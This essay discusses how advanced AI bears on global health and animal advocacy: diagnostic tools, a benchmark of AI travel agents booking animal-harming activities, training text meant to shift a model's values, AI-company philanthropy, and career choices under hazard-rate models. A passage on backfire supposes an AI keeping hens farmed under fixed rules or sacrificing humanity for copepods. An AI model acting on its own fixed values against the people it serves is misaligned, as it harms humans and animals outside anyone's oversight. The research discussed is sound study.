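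The photographs date from 2018, and AI has improved so much since then that the 17 per cent figure is no guide to current models. But suitable images are still scarce. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* found in 2025 that developers still trained skin models mostly on images of lighter skin. Under Development reports that general AI models from 2025 scored below 20 per cent on West African images of some neglected diseases, including leprosy. Changing a cut-off won't fix this, because somebody has to collect and label the missing photographs. A doctor in Kampala who knows no programming could do that useful work.

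### AI tools for animal advocates

There is much less evidence about AI tools for animal advocacy. Groups such as Open Paws and AI Impact Hub help advocates use AI in their work. *How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* suggests using AI to find and lobby companies and governments that might be open to welfare reforms. Its author expects the advantage to be brief, because every other interest group will soon have similar tools. This gives advocates a reason to start early, though what works this year may not work in three years.

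The researchers who advised Anima International recommended this kind of near-term use, including tools to enforce welfare pledges. AI could read a food company's reports and menus from every country where the company operates, detect a missed cage-free deadline, and draft a letter to the managers. This would suit advocates who expect transformative AI soon and want companies to keep their old pledges. But the company usually knows it has missed the deadline, and it may respond only if the charity can embarrass it publicly or persuade its customers to complain. AI also can't find out how hens live if nobody publishes the information.

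A charity could test such a tool cheaply by using AI to follow up a random half of its overdue pledges and handling the rest as usual. After a year, it should compare how many hens had left cages in each group. Almost any AI tool would look successful if the charity counted letters or reports instead.

### Would an AI agent book a bullfight?

Advocates who want to influence AI need to know how it treats animals now. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading AI models as travel agents. In one test, a customer asks for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and doesn't mention animals. The AI can book a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, or one of five activities that don't harm animals, such as a flamenco show. Other tests involved elephant rides, horse racing and marine parks.

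A model that picked at random would have chosen a harmless activity 65 per cent of the time, and none of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest with 64.7 per cent, while GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, scored only 19 per cent. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made the harmful activity the best match for the customer's request, so a model that simply tried to please the customer would usually choose it. The results therefore don't show that the models prefer cruelty. But an AI that gives people what they ask for would treat many other animals the same way.

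Every model chose harmless activities more often, by between 17 and 77 percentage points, when it worked for a fictional travel company that said it favoured experiences that are good for people, animals and places. Claude Opus 4.8 chose them 94 per cent of the time. An advocate could therefore ask real travel companies to add a few sentences to their AI's instructions. This would resemble an ordinary corporate campaign and produce results within weeks, though a company that earns money from elephant rides might refuse.

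On average, the models avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83 per cent of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1 per cent of the time. They more often avoided activities whose cruelty had received more attention in news articles, internet searches and Wikipedia. If the models learned this from what people write, ordinary campaigns against bullfighting may already be influencing AI. The evidence for this is weak, since there were only 13 activities and Brazilek and colleagues couldn't see what text the models had learned from.

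Other researchers have started to test how AI systems behave when being kind means giving something up. For example, *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will make this kind of sacrifice to avoid killing animals.

### Training text that favours animals

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to change a model's values directly. They had an AI write about 3,000 documents, many styled as institutional reports, in which people who considered animal welfare got better results. The documents never told the reader to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on this text and asked it 26 questions about situations involving animals. It scored 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and compassionate answers.

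The model also became more compassionate towards people, although the documents were about animals. The comparison was unequal, though, because the documents gave the model about 27 times as much relevant text to learn from. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own writing.

The gain also disappeared after Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained the model on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. AI companies do far more training than that after a model has learned from documents. They also use far more text in the earlier stage, so the effect might last longer in a large model. Still, advocates can't rely on publishing kind stories about hens to influence future AI. They would probably need an AI company to help preserve the effect.

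### Company principles, the EU's code and access for poor countries

Some advocates therefore approach AI companies and governments. Anthropic has included animal welfare in Claude's written principles, but this hasn't been enough to make Claude avoid harming animals when a customer wants something else. When acting as a travel agent, Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than chance at avoiding activities that harm animals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a harmless activity at most 40 per cent of the time.

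The EU has a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that their general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act. Brazilek and colleagues write that the code identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk, which advocates can cite when they talk to companies. But the code singles out four risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harm to animals isn't one of them, so a company can probably follow the code and do very little about it.

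In global health, the closest equivalent is work on poor countries' access to AI. Rethink Priorities wants funders to study whether AI companies could give better access to governments that use it well and limit its use for repression. It also recommends helping poor countries regulate AI and negotiate over patents and trade. These are proposals, and nobody has measured their effects.

The Penda trial shows why regulators may need help. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its responsibilities, so the researchers relied on ethics committees and their own safety board. Penda also designed the tool so that it could switch to another company's model. A health ministry that required this flexibility when buying AI would be much better off if its supplier raised prices or withdrew. Someone who has spent ten years buying medicines for a government might be very good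 at this work.

### Could animal-friendly AI keep farms open?

*How should we adapt animal advocacy to near-term AGI?* suggests that the movement should try to align advanced AI, and the people who control it, with animals' interests by 2030. Its author used to work towards ending factory farming by 2100. On this view, advocates can't wait until AGI arrives, because the change may be so chaotic that nobody will listen to them, or the people in charge may already have blocked outside influence. Contacts at AI companies would still be useful if AGI took decades.

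The researchers who advised Anima International are much less convinced. They think that most of the ways advocates now help animals will stop working once AI transforms the world, and that attempts to shape AI's values could fail at several points. Companies may adopt completely different training methods, or remove anything that annoys customers, such as a refusal to explain how to cook veal. Even if the values last, competition or human decisions may matter more than the AI's values.

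They also warn that success could backfire. Suppose advocates teach a powerful AI detailed rules about how farmers should treat hens, but factory farming would otherwise end because nobody needs animals for food any more. The AI might then keep hens on farms that follow the rules. Fixed rules could also get in the way if AI was helping people reach better moral views of their own.

This would require a very powerful AI that treats a rule about how to keep hens as a reason to keep them. That seems a strange mistake for a very intelligent system, though people sometimes defend a practice because they have made it more humane. Teaching general concern for animals instead of detailed rules would reduce the danger, and the researchers prefer this approach. But general concern can go wrong too. For example, an AI might sacrifice humanity for the sake of copepods. *Animal advocates should respond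 to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* supports work on AI values but lists some nearer-term dangers. Advocates could alienate the AI researchers they need, or make models so insistent about animals that the public turns against the idea.

Even a moderate chance of backfiring greatly reduces the value of this work. Suppose, using invented numbers, a change to AI's values has a 6 per cent chance of lasting and making a difference to animals. If the difference is always good, the work is worth 6 per cent of the full benefit. If it is good 60 per cent of the time and equally bad the other 40 per cent, the work is worth only 1.2 per cent (0.06 × (0.6 − 0.4)). The value of the work therefore depends heavily on having a specific reason to expect a good result.

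In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's experiment, later training soon removed the effect in a small model, which supports the sceptics' point about persistence. The experiment provides no evidence about backfiring. The researchers still think that more animal-friendly AI would probably be good and that people with the right contacts may do valuable work on it, but they oppose moving money to it from other promising projects.

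### Flexible capacity

The researchers would rather build what they call flexible capacity, meaning people, money and knowledge that could help animals in many different futures. An animal charity might train a few staff in AI policy, get to know people at AI companies, and raise money from people who have invested in AI. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* also suggests building savings, so that a charity can act quickly at an important moment without worrying as much about what its funders think.

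It is hard to tell whether flexible capacity is working, because a charity that is always preparing has no results for a donor to check. The money it saves could also have helped animals straight away. Donors could judge the charity better if it named the events it was preparing for, such as a new farm law or an AI company rewriting its principles, and reported afterwards what it had done about them.

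The researchers' other main recommendation is to watch for bad lock-ins. One person could check draft farm laws and international agreements for clauses that might keep animal farms going after people no longer need them. This would cost little, but the researchers didn't know of any specific opportunities and didn't recommend spending much money yet. They had spent only two or three days on the whole question and called their review very shallow, so more research could easily change their advice.

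### Old work with a new label

A charity can add "AI" to a project's name because funders are interested in AI. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* argues that many efforts to train advocates in AI only make their existing plans more efficient, when the plans need to change. That criticism is fair if the charity says it is preparing for transformative AI, but it doesn't apply to a tool that helps patients or hens this year. AI Consult, for example, is ordinary health care with better software, and Penda should judge it by whether patients recover.

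One way to tell whether a charity has adapted to AI is to ask what it would do differently if it learned that transformative AI would arrive in 2030 instead of 2060. An animal charity that uses AI to write to companies about pledges for 2040 hasn't adapted if its plan would be the same for either date. A charity that stops asking for 2040 pledges and moves its staff to getting overdue ones fulfilled has adapted, even if it never uses AI.

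If a project claims that its effects will outlast the transition, its staff should be able to explain what will make those effects last. An advocate who gets a clause into a long-lasting treaty can point to the treaty, but one who persuades a company to change one model's training needs a reason to think the company will do the same for the next. A conference on AI and animals may lead to either outcome, but it is reasonable to ask the organisers which decisions they hope to influence and who will make them.

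Rethink Priorities advises funders of AI tools not to favour a project for being new, and to pay for the staff and infrastructure that make it usable. A tuberculosis programme that uses software to read X-rays should be able to say how many more people it will treat than if it spent the same money on nurses or sputum tests. A programme that has measured only the software's accuracy can't say that yet.

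## What should someone choosing a career do with the argument?

*We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains why the careers organisation 80,000 Hours moved most of its effort to AI. The organisation thought AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people had a better chance of influencing it before laws and norms were in place. It concluded that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involve AGI, though it doesn't think everyone should work on AI. The announcement originally mentioned AGI by 2030. In early 2026, before AI's autumn results in mathematics, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade" because it had come to think AGI was likelier to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

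In September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed seven core problems, in this order: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, conflict between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change. In *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025), the organisation called even the problems near the bottom far more pressing than those most people work on. It also said that factory farming or global health might be more promising if AI progress levels off. So 80,000 Hours gives these causes lower priority mainly because it thinks AI work is more important, and much less because it thinks AI makes work on them less valuable.

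80,000 Hours stopped investigating problems unrelated to advanced AI in April 2025 and warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current, so its ranking isn't a recent assessment of farming or health. It also thinks people may achieve 100 times as much in a job that suits them better, which could easily matter more than a difference of a few places in the ranking. For those who stay in other causes, it suggests looking for work that produces results sooner, or changing their plans to account for transformative AI.

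In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a "third way" for effective altruism, rather than letting it fade into the AI safety movement or retreat to its traditional causes. The movement would keep working on global health and animal welfare but add neglected problems that AGI could create, such as coups carried out with AI and the treatment of digital minds. He suggested that about 15 per cent of people in the movement should work mainly on the new problems for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. He admitted that these fields don't yet have room for many people.

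Nick Laing, replying to MacAskill, worried about moving people too soon. He pointed out that most of the largest charities are over 50 years old, and that someone who has spent years becoming useful in a field gives up that progress by leaving. This is a good reason for experienced people to be cautious, but it doesn't apply to a student who hasn't made such progress yet.

### Money from AI companies

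Funders have responded to AI mostly by spending more. According to GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, its $276 million grant will prevent about 67,000 deaths by buying 92 million bed nets, half of which would probably not have reached anyone otherwise. The grant works out to roughly $4,100 per death prevented. Coefficient Giving (2026) supplied $212 million of the money and GiveWell supplied the rest.

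In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), GiveWell expected its grants to reach about $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, and said it was preparing for several times as much. It had also lowered its funding bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, a fixed measure of how much good a dollar does. GiveWell (2026) explains that when it expects more money, it can lower the bar and fund good programmes that are not quite as cost-effective.

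At the lower bar, a donor's last dollar does about a quarter less good than before, but someone who can find better ways to spend the money becomes more valuable. GiveWell has increased its research team from 38 to 79 in two years and is still hiring. Its forecast grants come to nearly $13 million per researcher. Suppose a new researcher's work lets GiveWell spend $13 million on programmes worth 8 times the benchmark instead of 6 times. That adds as much good as donating another $4.3 million to the weaker programmes. If GiveWell would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the researcher's own contribution is much smaller.

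Charities that deliver aid also need people and equipment before they can use more money. Coefficient Giving says one reason for giving early is that charities need time to hire staff and move into new regions. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, has spent months working out what would stop it from growing. Some recipients don't own a phone, so GiveDirectly has raised money for a supply chain that can provide many more phones (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

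There is less evidence about animal charities' plans. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that he expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy, much of it from medium-sized donors. Animal charities could gain proportionally more than global health charities. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts philanthropic spending against factory farming at only about $400 million a year. The shares that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to donate were worth $112 billion at the offer price when the company went public in November 2026. If 2 per cent of that went to farmed animals over ten years, it would add $224 million a year, an increase of more than half. A field growing that fast would immediately need experienced managers and campaigners, so animal charities should start training them before the money arrives.

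### How reliable is the money?

Little of the new Anthropic money is available to spend yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The share price fell below the $83 offer price within five days (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* that the debut also failed to revive investors' enthusiasm for AI shares, which had been falling that autumn. The Against Malaria Foundation will receive any shares Coefficient Giving gets from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies, but the gift won't produce cash for some time, according to *Coefficient Giving supports AMF with significant gift*.

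If Anthropic's shares lost three-quarters of their value, the founders' pledge would still be worth $28 billion, 28 times what GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. The greater uncertainty is what the founders will fund, and when. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations, but these could spend most of their money on AI safety or American science. Coefficient Giving calls its $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations a one-off, and says the future funding it expects may never materialise.

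The money may also be least available when these careers would last longest. AI shares will probably be worth most if AI keeps improving quickly, but that is also when long projects are most likely to be cut short. If progress stalls, people will have decades to work on malaria and factory farming, but much of the expected money may disappear. Someone joining a charity because it is growing should therefore ask whether it could still pay them if AI shares collapsed.

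The shortage of skilled people may not last either. MacAskill expects charities to be able to buy more of their labour from AI companies as AI improves. More money is therefore a good reason to take a job in 2027, but a weak reason to start ten years of training for one.

### The cost of a long training

A donor can pay for bed nets today, but someone who wants to help as a surgeon has to train first, and AI may transform the world before they finish. The table uses the hazard formula to show how many years of a thirty-year career a person can expect to work before that happens. The last column shows how much more useful the training must make each working year to justify the delay.

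| Chance of transformation | Starting now | Starting after ten years of training | Each year must be this many times as useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 19.4 years | 14.3 years | 1.4 |
| 10% a year | 8.6 years | 3.0 years | 2.9 |
| Equally likely to be 3% or 10% | 14.0 years | 8.6 years | 1.6 |
| 10% a year for ten years, then 3% | 11.0 years | 6.8 years | 1.6 |

The last row reflects MacAskill's point that AI is improving quickly partly because companies are rapidly increasing their spending on it, which they can't keep doing for ever. If better-than-human AI hasn't arrived in ten years, he expects the annual chance of it arriving to fall a lot. Someone who finishes a long training before AI transforms the world may therefore have more time left than today's forecasts suggest.

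The table counts nothing after the transformation, although a surgeon in rural Malawi could still be needed for years after AI has transformed California.

Training can also be worth far more than the table requires. In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising through a government might be 10 or even 100 times as able to help as a new graduate. He described three scenarios: AGI by about 2030, AGI a few years later because of bottlenecks, or a plateau that could last decades. He thinks students should mostly plan for the second, because they can do little if AGI arrives before they graduate. People with established careers have less to gain from further preparation, so they can concentrate on the first.

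AI careers have a training delay too. MacAskill estimated that members of university groups, who are typically about 20, need three years before they contribute much to AI safety. A student who leaves medicine for AI safety would still face a delay, though a shorter one.

### A student who wants to be a doctor

Suppose an 18-year-old has a place to study medicine and hopes to work on health in poor countries. She will need about ten years to become a specialist, though she will treat patients under supervision well before then. Once she is working, her patients benefit almost immediately, so nearly all the risk from AI comes from the delay before she starts.

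For someone training as a clinician, AI is most likely to take over the diagnostic part of her job, since it already does better than Kenyan and Rwandan clinicians on written cases. Surgery and difficult births should need people for longer. Her training will be most useful if AI stalls, spreads slowly or faces strict limits. If AI goes so well that robots can perform surgery in every village, her training will no longer be needed, but her patients will still be treated.

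Her alternative to medicine may be something other than AI safety, especially if she dislikes programming and doesn't want to work in government. Suppose she would instead take a three-year statistics degree and then plan vaccination campaigns. If both careers last thirty years, medicine starts seven years later. At a 3 per cent hazard rate, a year of her work as a doctor has to be 1.24 times as useful as a year of planning campaigns to make up for the delay, and at 10 per cent it has to be 2.1 times as useful.

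If she thinks medicine would be one and a half times as useful, it is the better choice as long as the hazard rate is below about 5.6 per cent, which gives an even chance of transformation within 12 years. If she thinks it would be twice as useful, it is the better choice as long as the rate is below 9.4 per cent, which gives an even chance within seven years. The possibility that AI transforms the world within three years should not affect her choice, because she would still be studying either way.

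Where she works could matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours estimates that a year at an organisation like the Malaria Consortium might improve health as much as 300 years in a typical healthcare job in a rich country. The estimate is rough because it is based on what the same money buys in each place, not on what individual employees achieve. But if she trains in London and stays there, she will probably lose far more of her intended impact than she would have lost to AI.

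Medicine also leaves her with choices. After qualifying, she could skip specialist training and help clinics introduce tools like AI Consult, run vaccine trials or prepare for pandemics. She could start some of this as a student by spending a year with a health programme abroad. If she is undecided between the two degrees, the chance to leave early is a reason to lean towards medicine, provided she would be willing to leave.

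### An experienced cage-free campaigner

A campaigner who has spent twelve years negotiating with food companies is already trained. He can persuade a supermarket to fulfil an overdue pledge this year, and hens will benefit as soon as it changes supplier. 80,000 Hours credits one set of cage-free campaigns, which cost about $85 million over ten years, with sparing around a billion chickens from cages. That is less than nine cents per bird, though some companies might have changed without the campaigns.

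AI can already check menus and draft his letters. The trust of a manager who has known him for years would be harder to replace, at least while people still run supermarkets. His work is useful if companies keep farming hens for a few more years, as they would in most futures where AI later closes the farms.

Suppose each change he wins helps hens for ten years, after which a new law would have required it anyway. His work then keeps 85 per cent of its value at a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year, and 59 per cent at 10 per cent a year. If he thinks there is an even chance that AI arrives within about two years, the rate is roughly 30 per cent a year and his work keeps 23 per cent of its value.

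His best alternative might be persuading AI companies to make their models treat animals better. He already knows how to negotiate with a company that doesn't want to change. Todd says people without a background in AI can move into communications and policy jobs within a couple of months. But we will assume that the campaigner would need two years to build contacts as good as his present ones, and that anything he achieves before the transformation would last through it.

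At a hazard rate of 3 per cent, he should move only if a year of the new work would do at least 90 per cent as much good as a year of campaigning if AI posed no hazard. At 10 per cent the threshold falls to 72 per cent, and at 30 per cent to 46 per cent. His estimate of how much good the new work would do has to allow for the real chance that it fails or backfires. So he could reasonably stay even if he expects AI within ten years, but he has a much stronger reason to move if he expects it within two or three and has a specific opening at an AI company.

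If he stays, new money could change the best use of his time. A charity that suddenly hired ten campaigners would need somebody to teach them, and a person who had won dozens of negotiations might achieve more by teaching than by winning another.

### A development economist

An economist in her late thirties studies how poor countries grow. She plans to follow 5,000 children for fifteen years to learn whether better secondary schools raise their earnings. Governments couldn't use the results until the study ended. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of transforming the world each year, there is a 21 per cent chance that it won't have done so by then. If the yearly chance is 3 per cent, there is a 63 per cent chance that it won't have.

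She could instead evaluate health programmes for a funder, and her findings might change where money goes within two years. At 10 per cent, the school study would have to be 3.9 times as valuable as the evaluations to justify waiting the extra thirteen years. At 3 per cent, it would have to be only 1.5 times as valuable, which is quite possible if several governments would use the results to redesign their schools.

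Another threat to her work is that AI can already do much of an economist's reading, coding and statistical analysis, and it is improving quickly. But it can't measure what a child will earn at 30 until the child is 30, and a finance minister may still want advice from someone they know. Fieldwork also remains important. Before making the bed-net grant, GiveWell paid a Congolese firm to interview households and community leaders about earlier campaigns, and the interviews confirmed records of who had received nets. A funder with a growing budget needs economists now who can design such surveys and notice when the answers don't make sense.

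Her skills would also carry over to other causes. 80,000 Hours describes Richard, who worked on international development policy. After learning about factory farming, he moved to the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. The institute has helped secure £27 million from the British government for these alternatives. The economist could make a similar move without a new degree, though she would have to build new contacts.

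She might do more good by keeping her job and changing her research topic. MacAskill thinks development work has a lot to gain from studying how the arrival of AGI could benefit the global poor, and Coefficient Giving has asked for proposals on what transformative AI means for its health and wellbeing grants. She could test ways of paying a share of AI profits directly to families whose governments are weak or corrupt. Unlike the school study, this research would become more valuable if AI made a few companies enormously rich, provided she finished in time and somebody was willing to pay. A three-year project has a 73 per cent chance of finishing before the transformation if the annual hazard rate is 10 per cent, and a 34 per cent chance if it is 30 per cent.

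If she thinks the rate is 10 per cent, she should probably give up the school study unless she can make it useful much sooner, for example by publishing two-year results on attendance and test scores. At 3 per cent, she could reasonably go ahead with the full fifteen-year study and run the trial of payments alongside it.
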